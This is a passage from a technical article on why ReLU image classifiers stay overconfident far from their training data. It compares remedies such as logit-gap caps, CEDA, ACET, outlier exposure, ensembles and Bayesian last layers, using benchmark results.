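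Confidence that stays constant far from the training data can still exceed the threshold. If we remove $h_2$ from the one-input network, the logits are 0, 0 and 1 everywhere to the left of 1. The confidence there is 0.58, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects these inputs. If $C$ were 5 instead of 1, the confidence would be 0.987 and the classifier would accept them all.

This exception is probably small in practice. If the $n$ weight vectors are perpendicular to one another, the cone contains $2^{-n}$ of all directions, about one in a thousand for ten units. Wider layers may have no such cone at all. If the weight vectors point in random directions, the chance that one exists is one half with twice as many units as inputs, and about 0.0005 with 40 units and ten inputs. Image networks often have far more units than inputs in their first layer, although their weights are not random. A later layer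 could still switch off entirely and block the signal, unless a skip connection carries the signal past it. This cannot happen with leaky ReLU units, because they are never completely off.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports experiments in which predictions often drift towards a fixed value as inputs get less like the training data. That value is frequently close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that guess would give every class the same probability, and a confidence threshold would reject the input. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns only the limit along a ray. Confidence can fall for a long way along the ray before it starts to rise, and ordinary unfamiliar photographs may not be far enough out to reach the rise.

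### A cap on the logit gap

Hein and colleagues conclude more broadly from their theorem that "techniques which operate on the output of the classifier cannot identify these inputs". The proof doesn't support this if "output" includes the logits. It shows that the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, so an extremely large gap is a sign that something is wrong.

This suggests a rule that is not in their paper. Let $G$ be the largest logit gap on the training set, which is finite because the training set is finite. With a cap $c$ above $G$, the classifier answers only if its confidence reaches the usual threshold and its logit gap is at most $c$. The cap rejects no training example. Wherever the theorem applies, the gap eventually exceeds $c$ and stays above it, so the classifier abstains on far-away inputs in almost every direction. In the one-input network, the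 largest logit gap for inputs between −2 and 2 is 1, and a cap of 3 rejects every input below −3 or above 3.

The rule needs the logits, or at least very precise arithmetic. Softmax maps all large logit gaps to values just below 1, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) notes that an input ten times as far from a class boundary as another can get nearly the same score. In 32-bit arithmetic, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. A user who sees only the rounded probabilities can't apply a cap above that gap, so Hein and colleagues' claim holds to this extent.

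The cap also fails at middle distances. The gap changes continuously along a ray, so if it is below $c$ when the input leaves the familiar region, it must pass through every value from there up to $c$ before it exceeds the cap. The classifier therefore answers on at least one stretch of the ray, provided that some gaps below $c$ give confidence above the threshold. In the one-input network, a confidence threshold of 0.9 and a cap of 3 leave such a stretch between about 2.6 and 3.

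In other directions, an input can move much farther before the classifier abstains. If the gap grows by 0.01 per unit of distance and the cap is 12, the input may move about 1,200 units. The growth rate gets arbitrarily close to zero near directions in which two classes tie, so no single distance guarantees abstention in every direction. In a cone where every hidden unit is off, the gap stays constant and may never reach the cap.

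OpenMax, an older method, uses the logits in a similar way. Hein and colleagues cite its original paper, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), as an example of a rejection option. According to *MetaMax* (2022), OpenMax averages the logit vectors of each class and measures how far a new input's logit vector lies from these averages. It fits a statistical model to the largest distances among correctly classified training examples, uses that model to revise the highest logits, and adds a score for an unknown class.

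Whether the distance between logit vectors can flag inputs far from the training data depends on how it is measured. Euclidean distance grows without limit when the logits do, so it eventually exceeds any distance found in the training set. Cosine distance, which the OpenMax paper also tries, compares only the directions of the vectors. As the input moves away, its logit vector approaches a fixed direction, so the cosine distance approaches a constant, which may be within the range found in the training set.

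Capping the logit gap does little to reject ordinary unfamiliar photographs. In Liu and colleagues' example, a house number gets a confidence of 0.99 among ten classes, so its logit gap is between 4.6 and 6.8. The familiar image next to it has a confidence that rounds to 1.0, so its gap is probably larger. If so, a cap that accepts the familiar image also accepts the house number.

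## Training the network to be unsure on noise images

The theorem assumes inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1. A noise image of 32 by 32 colour pixels has 3,072 values, each a random number between 0 and 1. The largest is usually above 0.999, so multiplying the image by almost any factor above 1 takes it out of range. One could therefore object that far-away inputs have little practical relevance for an image classifier.

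### High confidence inside the pixel range

Hein and colleagues measured how much the limit protected the networks of 2018. They multiplied uniform noise images by a growing factor $\alpha$ until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, and repeated this 10,000 times for each network. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It was 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

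They then projected the scaled images back into the pixel range, setting every value above 1 to 1. Confidence was still above 95% for 98.7% of the images on MNIST and for at least 99.8% on the other three datasets. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at 1, so the image is mostly white with darker specks, like an overexposed photograph. A camera could in principle produce it, and a classifier with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept it.

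In these networks, the confidence rose within the pixel range. The theorem doesn't predict this, since the rise could have come only outside that range. Some noise images get high confidence without any scaling. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.825 on smoothed noise, and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 81.8% of the noise images. With its threshold set the same way, the MNIST network accepted none of its noise images.

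### CEDA and ACET

Hein and colleagues responded by changing the training. Their simpler method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), mixes noise images into the training data and penalises confidence on them. With $p_k$ for the softmax probability of class $k$, the network minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, E_Z\Big[\max_k \log p_k(Z)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual loss on the $N$ labelled training images. In the second term, $Z$ is a random noise image and the quantity in brackets is the logarithm of the network's confidence on it. This term is lowest when the network gives all classes equal probability, which with ten classes means a confidence of 0.1. Hein and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$, so half of every training batch was noise.

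Half of the noise images start as training images with their pixels shuffled, and the other half as uniform noise. A Gaussian filter with a width of 1 to 2.5 pixels then blurs each image, turning the fine static into smoother blotches. Blurring lowers the contrast, so a final step stretches the values to fill the range from 0 to 1.

CEDA lowers the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on new noise images of this kind to 0.100, the lowest possible value. But the network can still be confident on images very close to the noise images it was trained on. To find such images, Hein and colleagues started from a noise image and took 200 small gradient steps to increase the network's confidence, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. The resulting images, called adversarial noise, still look like noise to a person, but the CEDA network's mean confidence on them is 0.985.

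A rough calculation suggests why training on random noise prepares the network poorly for this search. Suppose the logit gap is linear near a noise image and depends equally strongly on all 3,072 values. If each value changes at random by up to 0.3, most of the effects cancel. A search chooses the sign of each change so that the effects add up, which moves the gap about $\sqrt{3 \times 3072} \approx 96$ times as far as a typical random change. Random training samples almost never include such points.

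The second method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), puts the search inside the training loop. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda\, E_Z\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\Big],$$

where the condition on $u$ says that no value may differ from the noise image by more than 0.3. At each training step the search takes 40 steps of 0.0075, just enough to move a value by the full 0.3, and the network then trains on the most confident image found. This makes training much slower, about as slow as adversarial training, which uses the same kind of search to protect a network against small changes to real images.

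The search might turn noise into an actual picture of a cat, and the penalty would then apply to a correct answer. Hein and colleagues argue that this almost certainly won't happen with smoothed noise. The error rates on ordinary CIFAR-10 images support them: 8.87% for both plain training and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET.

### What the trained networks reject

The table shows how much of each OOD collection the three CIFAR-10 networks reject when the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test images.

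| OOD inputs | Plain training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 21.7% | 85.4% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 28.5% | 28.0% | 28.9% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 33.3% | 32.0% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet photographs, without classes similar to CIFAR-10's | 30.2% | 29.6% | 32.2% |
| Noise | 18.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Searched-for noise | 0.0% | 1.7% | 99.2% |

ACET reduces the share of house numbers accepted (FPR95) from 0.783 to 0.118, but the share of CIFAR-100 photographs accepted only from 0.715 to 0.711. On searched-for noise, the AUROC is 0.035 for plain training, 0.032 for CEDA and 0.999 for ACET. An AUROC near 0.03 means that nearly every searched-for noise image gets higher confidence than nearly every real photograph.

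The improvement on house numbers is striking because neither method trained on them. Almost all of it comes from the noise, since the search adds less than three percentage points. Cropped house numbers are fairly smooth and simple, so they may resemble blurred noise more than photographs of animals and vehicles do.

The other networks show a similar pattern. For the network trained on house numbers, ACET cut FPR95 on classrooms from 0.324 to 0.012. For the one trained on CIFAR-100, it cut FPR95 on house numbers from 0.865 to 0.345, but FPR95 on CIFAR-10 photographs barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.860. For the one trained on digits, FPR95 on handwritten letters fell only from 0.374 to 0.313. Some of those errors are unavoidable, because a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero.

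MNIST is also the only dataset where CEDA was enough against noise found by search. Its AUROC there was 0.998, compared with 0.992 for ACET. On the other three datasets, CEDA's AUROC was at most 0.062.

ACET's 0.999 comes from a test that closely resembles its training. Both use the same noise recipe and the same limit of 0.3, and the test differs only in using more search steps. A failed search also doesn't prove that no confident image exists nearby, which is why some later detectors have a certified upper limit on confidence instead.

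### The theorem still applies after training

A network trained with ACET is still a ReLU network, so its confidence still tends to 1 along almost every ray. Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling experiment with ACET to measure how far inputs must be scaled before the confidence gets close to 1.

| Trained on | Median factor for 99.9% confidence, plain | Same, ACET | Above 95% after projection, plain | Same, ACET |
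|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | $3.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The factor is finite on every dataset. On CIFAR-100 it didn't change, even though the share of confident predictions after projection fell from 99.8% to zero. ACET apparently lowered that network's confidence inside the pixel range but did little outside it. On SVHN, half of the projected images still get a confidence above 95%, so ACET doesn't fully fix the problem even for valid images.

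On MNIST, this training appears to fix the problem. With ten classes, a confidence of 99.9% requires a logit gap of about 6.9 to 9.1. If the gap only gets that large at a factor of $3 \times 10^{15}$, it grows on average by two or three quadrillionths per unit of $\alpha$. Two or more classes are then very nearly tied for the steepest slope, and the theorem makes an exception for exact ties. A confidence threshold would abstain along these rays at any distance that could matter in practice.

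But the experiment covers few directions. Uniform noise has only positive values, and every such image lies about 30 degrees from the direction of a plain white image, whereas two random directions in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images are almost perpendicular. The training noise comes from the same narrow range of directions, so the result is little evidence about rays on which some values become negative. The 0.0% after projection is also weaker evidence than it seems, because at a factor of $3 \times 10^{15}$ practically every pixel ends up at 1, and the test images are nearly all the same white square.

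A confidence threshold therefore doesn't make an ACET network abstain on inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, offer the method for bounded inputs, and conclude that only a different architecture can remove the problem.

### Real photographs in place of noise

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed a very similar scheme at about the same time, with real images as the examples of what to be unsure about. For CIFAR networks they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection gathered from the web, after removing the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. They took a trained classifier and trained it for ten more epochs (passes over the training set) with an added penalty on each outlier image $x'$,

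$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'),$$

which is again lowest when all $K$ classes have equal probability.

The two penalties differ most on outliers that the network classifies with high confidence. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.999 on an outlier, the gradient with respect to the top logit is only 0.001 for CEDA's penalty but 0.899 for the outlier exposure penalty. Training with CEDA could therefore in theory leave the most confident mistakes uncorrected, although its perfect score on fresh noise suggests that this didn't happen.

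Outlier exposure raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 network from 0.893 to 0.978, averaged over eight OOD collections. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the OOD images, where ACET had not helped, it raised the AUROC from 0.879 to 0.933. AUROC is safer to compare than FPR95, because Hendrycks and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of familiar images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images.

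The gain is much smaller in some other hard cases. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, AUROC rose from 0.754 to 0.757. For a network trained on 365 types of scene and tested on 69 new types, it rose from 0.615 to 0.631.

Hendrycks and colleagues also used training images with added noise as outliers. The network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of OOD input. This fits most of the CIFAR-10 results for CEDA, which helped with only one kind of real image, house numbers. Variety in the outliers seems to matter more than their number. 50,000 images from the web collection worked almost as well as more, whereas the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which cover only ten classes, hardly helped a CIFAR-100 network.

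Recent tests usually separate two levels of difficulty. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) calls a dataset near-OOD if it differs from the training data only in its classes, and far-OOD if it also differs obviously in style. Far-OOD images are still ordinary images with pixel values between 0 and 1, so they are not far away in the theorem's sense.

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, used the benchmark's newer version to compare outlier exposure with plain confidence. These are their FPR95 figures:

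| Trained on | Near-OOD, plain | Near-OOD, outlier exposure | Far-OOD, plain | Far-OOD, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 19.8% | 31.7% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.8% | 30.7% | 58.7% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 54.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% | 35.2% |

In the CIFAR-100 row, detection improved much more on the near-OOD images, which is odd because they are supposed to be harder. A likely reason is that both the outliers and part of the near-OOD test set came from Tiny ImageNet. The classes don't overlap, but the photographs probably look alike in other ways. On ImageNet-200, which has 200 of ImageNet's classes, the outliers were the other 800 ordinary classes, and the training brought almost no improvement.

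Wan and colleagues think part of the problem is that the penalty pushes the network toward equal probabilities for all classes. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but the penalty discourages the network from giving "truck" a higher probability. Their method instead uses a softened copy of the network's prediction as the target, made by dividing the logits by a learned temperature. It lowered FPR95 on the far-OOD images for CIFAR-100 from 54.8% to 46.1%, but on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200 only from 52.6% to 50.8%.

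*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain on ImageNet. The network also trains on outliers, but the reject rule compares how well an image's embedding fits a pattern learned from familiar images and one learned from outliers, instead of using confidence. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as familiar, FPR95 was 36.3% for the new score and 61.9% for standard outlier exposure. With 100 classes as familiar and 800 others as outliers, the gap narrowed to 63.6% for the new score and 69.2% for standard outlier exposure, and the new score had a worse AUROC, at 0.808 compared with 0.858.

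Training on outliers can also make a network unsure about inputs it should classify. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with Tiny ImageNet outliers. It got better at rejecting most collections of unseen classes, though not MNIST digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But its accuracy fell by over 10% on blurred or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on photographs of the same classes from other sources, all of which have a correct label. Wan and colleagues found a drop of only about half a percentage point on ordinary test images, so a user who checks only those could easily miss the larger losses elsewhere. According to *BootOOD* (2025), even a carefully chosen outlier set may not match the task when a classifier makes fine distinctions.

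### Why similar-looking images are a separate problem

Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many of them as trucks, with confidences that overlapped entirely with those for real trucks. Its training had required it to learn how trucks differ from cars, but not how they differ from dogs.

In a second experiment, the familiar classes were airplanes, cats and trucks, and the embeddings of dogs fell almost exactly on those of cats. A score based on distances between embeddings had an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. Two inputs with the same embedding also have the same logits and confidence, so no rule based on any of these can accept one and reject the other.

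The theorem doesn't explain this failure, because it describes the limit along a ray, and a photograph of a dog is no farther out than one of a cat. A network whose confidence fell to the minimum at great distances could still mistake the dog for a cat. The results on CIFAR-10 also show that the two problems are separate, since ACET nearly eliminated high confidence on noise images found by search but didn't change how often the network accepted CIFAR-100 photographs.

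Further evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested 14 larger networks on photographs of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50, which is a ReLU network, had an FPR95 of 77.4%. A small vision transformer, which the theorem does not cover because it uses smooth activations and layer normalisation, had 79.7%. The best result was 56.2%, from a very large transformer that was first trained on a much broader collection of images. One would expect this if the cause is missing features, because broader training gives a network more ways to tell a new object from a familiar one.

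## Abstaining when several networks disagree: ensembles, dropout and Bayesian weights

CEDA, ACET and outlier exposure all train a single network to give low-confidence predictions on certain inputs. Another approach is to use several networks, average their softmax outputs, and abstain when the average has low confidence. The networks all fit the training images, so they should agree on those, but training doesn't force them to agree on an out-of-distribution input, such as a photo of a carpet.

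The simplest version is an ensemble, in which the user trains perhaps five or twenty networks from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. It switches off a random selection of units on each pass and treats every pass as the answer of a different network. Bayesian methods replace the trained weights with a probability distribution over weights, then average over networks drawn from it. With $M$ networks, the average probability of class $k$ is

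$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x).$$

The usual rule is to abstain when the largest $\bar p_k$ is below a threshold. This doesn't distinguish uncertainty within each network from disagreement between them. If two networks both assign probability 0.5 to each of two classes, their average is the same as if one assigned probability 1 to the first class and the other assigned probability 1 to the second. Two other scores separate these cases. Class variance is the variance of each class's probability across networks, averaged over the classes, and is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, and is 0 in the first case and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ in the second.

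### All four scores level off

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) examined confidence, class variance, entropy and mutual information for inputs far from the training data. Their motivating example is a hospital whose patients or procedures gradually change. They therefore let one feature grow without limit while holding the others fixed, as Hoffmann and Klein later did with the date of a brain scan.

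Ulmer and Cinà build their proof on the linear regions in Hein and colleagues' theorem. They assume that the matrix $V$ of the last region the input enters has no zero entries, so every logit tends to plus or minus infinity as feature $d$ grows. They argue that the softmax then saturates and the gradient of every class probability tends to zero. From this they derive that the gradients of the average over networks and of all four scores also tend to zero, and conclude that the scores settle at fixed values.

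The conclusion is right, but the assumption about zeros is not quite the one needed. For example, the logits $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ have a matrix with no zero entries, but as $x_1$ grows, the probability of the first class stays at $1/(1+e^{-2x_2})$. This depends on $x_2$, so the gradient doesn't vanish. The score still settles, with or without an assumption about zeros, because every logit in the last region is a straight line in the growing feature, and the softmax of straight lines always has a limit.

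Ulmer and Cinà's second result adapts Hein and colleagues' theorem to a single growing feature. If column $d$ of $V$ also has no repeated entries, the probability of one class tends to 1.

### Far from the data, the average is a vote share

Ulmer and Cinà leave open which values the scores settle at. For an ensemble, the value follows from their second result. If every member ends up certain of one class, each member in effect casts one vote, and $\bar p_k$ tends to the share of members that vote for class $k$. The members' own entropies tend to zero, so mutual information becomes equal to the entropy of the average. With five members and two classes there are three possible outcomes:

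| Votes | Confidence | Class variance | Entropy and mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

A classifier with a threshold of 0.9 abstains unless the vote is unanimous. When it is, all four scores indicate complete certainty, so any threshold on them that rejects this input also rejects every other input.

Ensemble members can disagree a great deal near the data and still agree far from it. If five members' logit gaps in favor of class A grow at rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 per unit of distance, their average confidence is 0.57 at distance 1, 0.91 at distance 10 and above 0.9999 at distance 100. At large distances the softmax pushes every member's confidence close to 1, so the differences in growth rate no longer affect the average and only the class each member favors matters.

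How well an ensemble abstains therefore depends on how often its members vote for different classes. If five members voted at random between two classes, they would all agree in 1 of every 16 directions, and twenty members would all agree in about 1 of every 524,000. But the members share their training data, which makes them more likely to vote for the same class. If the examples on one edge of the training set all belong to class A, most members will probably extend class A outwards from there.

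With two input features, each member's boundary between two classes is a straight line far from the data. If two members' boundaries run at different angles, the members disagree in the wedge between them and agree elsewhere. A 20-degree wedge gets wider with distance, but it always covers 20 of the 360 degrees around the data.

Ulmer and Cinà's plots are consistent with this. They trained networks on 500 points from the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents, and mapped the scores over the surrounding plane. A single network, a network with Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open-ended regions of constant certainty, except along the class boundaries, where the scores kept changing however far out they looked. An anchored ensemble did noticeably better. This method pulls each member's weights towards a different random point during training, which keeps the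 members more diverse. With mutual information as the score, the anchored ensemble almost eliminated a band of false certainty that extended away from the data in the dropout plot.

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs. The theorem alone doesn't prove this for ensembles, because a fixed value can still meet the threshold for rejection. They accept that an ensemble with diverse members could succeed in theory. Their evidence that ordinary ensembles fail comes from the plots and from earlier experiments, including their own with medical records.

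### Gaussian weights in the last layer

A Bayesian network combines predictions from infinitely many networks, rather than the handful in an ensemble, and the user can adjust the distribution that determines how much those predictions vary. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that, with two classes, this approach can keep confidence below 1 however far an input is from the training data.

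Their least computationally demanding method changes only the last layer. The rest of the network still turns an input $x$ into an embedding $\phi(x)$, and the logit is $w^\top\phi(x)$, with a positive value favoring one class and a negative value the other. Ordinary training gives a single weight vector $\mu$. Without retraining, the last-layer Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian distribution centered on $\mu$, whose covariance $\Sigma$ comes from the curvature of the training objective. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would fit the training data much worse, and wide where the data hardly constrain the weights.

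For a given input, the logit is then also Gaussian, with mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. A standard approximation gives the average confidence as $\sigma(|z|)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and

$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^\top\phi(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)}}.$$

Since $z$ is zero exactly where the original logit is zero, the class boundary doesn't move and accuracy stays the same.

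Along a ray, the embedding eventually grows in proportion to distance. The numerator of $z$ then grows linearly, but so does the denominator, because the variance grows with the square of the distance. Their ratio tends to a constant. The numerator is at most the length of $\mu$ times the length of $\phi$, and the variance is at least $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, times the squared length of $\phi$. The length of $\phi$ cancels, which leaves

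$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\sigma(|z(\alpha x)|) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}}}\right).$$

Kristiadi and colleagues also proved a similar bound for Gaussian distributions over the weights of all layers.

The bound is always below 1, but a reject rule needs it to be below the threshold. These are its values for a weight vector of length 2:

| Smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ | Bound on far-away confidence | Guaranteed to abstain at a threshold of 0.9? |
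|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | yes |
| 1 | 0.96 | no |
| 0.01 | 1 minus about $10^{-14}$ | no |

The eigenvalue has to be at least about 2.1 to guarantee abstention at this threshold. A large training set makes that hard to achieve, because each example adds to the curvature that comes from the data. In the Laplace approximation, $\lambda_{\min}$ can't exceed $1/h$, where $h$ is the largest eigenvalue of this curvature. Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.99 on each of 10,000 training examples. With a weight vector of length 2, this requires an embedding component of 2.3 along $\mu$. Each example then adds $0.99\times0.01\times2.3^2\approx0.052$ to the curvature in that direction, so $h$ is at least about 520, $\lambda_{\min}$ is below 0.002, and the bound is practically 1.

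Confidence can stay well below 1 even when its upper bound is near 1, but the bound doesn't guarantee this. The actual limit of the confidence depends on the direction in which the embedding grows, and is 0.5 if that direction is perpendicular to $\mu$.

A second limitation applies to ReLU networks without additive constants. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence in such a network approaches its limit from below. Doubling the input doubles its embedding, so confidence keeps rising as the input is scaled up. A threshold that accepts a training image therefore also accepts every copy of it with pixel values multiplied by a number greater than one, however wide the Gaussian is. Most networks have additive constants, and their confidence can fall as the input grows.

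The bound is consistent with Ulmer and Cinà's theorem. Every network drawn from the Gaussian ends up certain, so the exact average is again a vote share, this time over infinitely many networks. Its limit is the probability that a random last layer votes for the more popular class. Both papers imply that confidence settles at a constant. Ulmer and Cinà emphasize that it stops responding to distance, and Kristiadi and colleagues that the constant is below 1. (The approximation shifts the numbers a little. For an eigenvalue of 1, the exact bound is 0.977 instead of 0.960.)

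### What the Laplace approximation does to scaled noise

The user can widen the Gaussian by raising the prior variance, which controls how far the weights can be from zero before the data are taken into account, but this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the variance by balancing the fit on held-out images against uncertainty on uniform noise images. Like CEDA, the method relies on noise, but only to choose this one setting.

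They first tested the last-layer method on pairs of classes that are easy to confuse, using uniform noise images multiplied by 100 as far-away inputs. On the MNIST pair, the plain network's mean confidence was 99.9% on digits and 100.0% on noise, with an AUROC of 0.002. The last-layer method lowered mean confidence to 79.4% on digits and 67.5% on noise, and raised the AUROC to 0.996. A user who kept a threshold of 0.9 would reject many familiar digits, so the threshold has to be lowered too. On the CIFAR-10 pair, mean confidence on noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, almost the minimum for two classes.

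Their theorem covers only two classes, but they also tested the method on more, with noise multiplied by 2,000. The table also includes a variant that needs more computation, the Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian on the weights of every layer.

| Trained on | Confidence on noise, plain | Last layer | All layers | AUROC, plain | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
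| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% | 0.119 | 0.996 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% | 0.028 | 0.999 | 0.842 |

The paper states that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data. This is false for the last-layer method on MNIST, because it gives nearly all the noise images higher confidence than the digits. The method lowered mean confidence on ordinary digits only from 99.2% to 98.4%, which suggests that the Gaussian was very narrow. On the other three datasets, its results are excellent and better than those of the all-layer method.

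The test somewhat favors the method, because unscaled noise of the same kind helped set the prior variance. Uniform noise also covers only a narrow range of directions, as in the experiments on ACET.

### Making the variance grow faster

Confidence levels off because the spread of the logit grows no faster than its mean. A second paper by the same group, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds infinitely many ReLU features to make the spread grow faster than the mean.

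With one input $x$, each added feature has the form $\max(0,x-c)$. It is zero up to the point $c$ and then rises. The points $c$ are evenly spaced from zero outwards, with no last one, and a mirror image of the construction covers negative inputs. Each feature gets a random weight with mean zero, so the features leave the average logit unchanged and add only variance. A feature that starts at $c$ contributes variance in proportion to $(x-c)^2$. In the limit of ever closer spacing, the total is

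$$s^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{s^2x^3}{3},$$

where $s^2$ sets the overall scale. If there were a last feature, no new ones would switch on beyond it, and the variance would eventually grow only quadratically. With more than one input, the method averages this quantity over the inputs.

The spread is the square root of the variance, so it now grows like $\alpha^{1.5}$, while the mean logit grows like $\alpha$. The ratio of mean to spread therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence then tends to $1/K$ along every ray from the origin, for any number of classes $K$. Each sampled network still puts nearly all its probability on one class, but random noise determines which class, and the predictions spread evenly over the classes.

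The proof uses the same kind of approximation as before, but the formula for two classes is enough to see the effect. Suppose the mean logit at distance $\alpha$ is $\alpha$ and its variance is $\alpha^2$, and compare this with an added variance of $\alpha^3/3$:

| Distance | Confidence, quadratic variance | Confidence, with the cubic term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
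| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

At distance 1 the added term has little effect, so the method can be added to a network that has already been trained. With any threshold above 0.5, the classifier rejects the input once it is far enough from the data, though that distance may be large if the threshold is close to 0.5. A larger $s^2$ makes confidence fall closer to the data.

In experiments with scaled-up test images from the four datasets, the plain last-layer method's confidence never quite fell to the minimum, and on MNIST it stayed far above that level. With the added features, confidence fell to the minimum at a modest scaling factor on all four datasets.

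The added variance depends only on how far the input is from the origin, where the method assumes the data to be, and not on disagreement about the training data. The guarantee therefore comes from a distance measure added to the classifier, much as in methods that add a model of how common an input is.

### Six methods on synthetic data

Unlike the experiments so far, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compares ensembles, dropout and Gaussian processes on data whose true probabilities are known. It uses two synthetic datasets. Each has two inputs and two classes, and the classes differ only in how their points' distances from the origin are distributed. They overlap so much that even a perfect classifier would be right only about 74% of the time.

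Grefsrud and colleagues tested each method on two datasets. Most of the training points lie within about 30 units of the origin in one and 20 in the other. The tests used 130 points between 80 and 120 units away and another 130 between 700 and 1,000, and were repeated for training sets of 250 to 10,000 points. Without any data, a classifier that starts from a flat prior should give each class a probability of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29.

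Four of the methods used ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 200 units:

- an ordinary ensemble of 20 networks
- an ensemble trained with "conflictual loss", which biases half of the members towards each class
- Monte Carlo dropout, with 200 passes per input
- evidential deep learning, in which one network estimates how much evidence there is for each class

The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates the joint distribution of inputs and classes.

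All six gave fairly accurate probabilities where there was plenty of data. Far from the data, the two ensembles and dropout gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about zero. If one member of a 20-member ensemble had given the opposite answer to the rest, the standard deviation would have been 0.22, so the members must have agreed almost completely. The exception was an ordinary ensemble trained on 5,000 points from the first dataset, whose members diverged. Varying the ensemble size from 5 to 50 members made no significant difference.

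The conflictual ensemble was unanimous too, although its training is meant to produce disagreement. The bias applies only at the training inputs, where it can shift a member's probabilities without changing which logit is steepest a thousand units away.

In the outer part of the second dataset, the networks' probabilities matched the true ones almost perfectly because extending the trend at the edge of the data happened to give the right answer. In the first dataset, the same kind of extrapolation first underestimated the probability of one class and then overestimated it. A classifier cannot distinguish these two cases using its training data.

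Evidential deep learning failed differently. The network turns each logit $f_k$ into an amount of evidence, $e_k=\log(1+e^{f_k})$, which is close to zero for very negative logits and close to $f_k$ for large positive ones. With two classes and $S = e_1+e_2+2$, the probability of class $k$ is $m_k=(e_k+1)/S$, and its uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{S+1}}.$$

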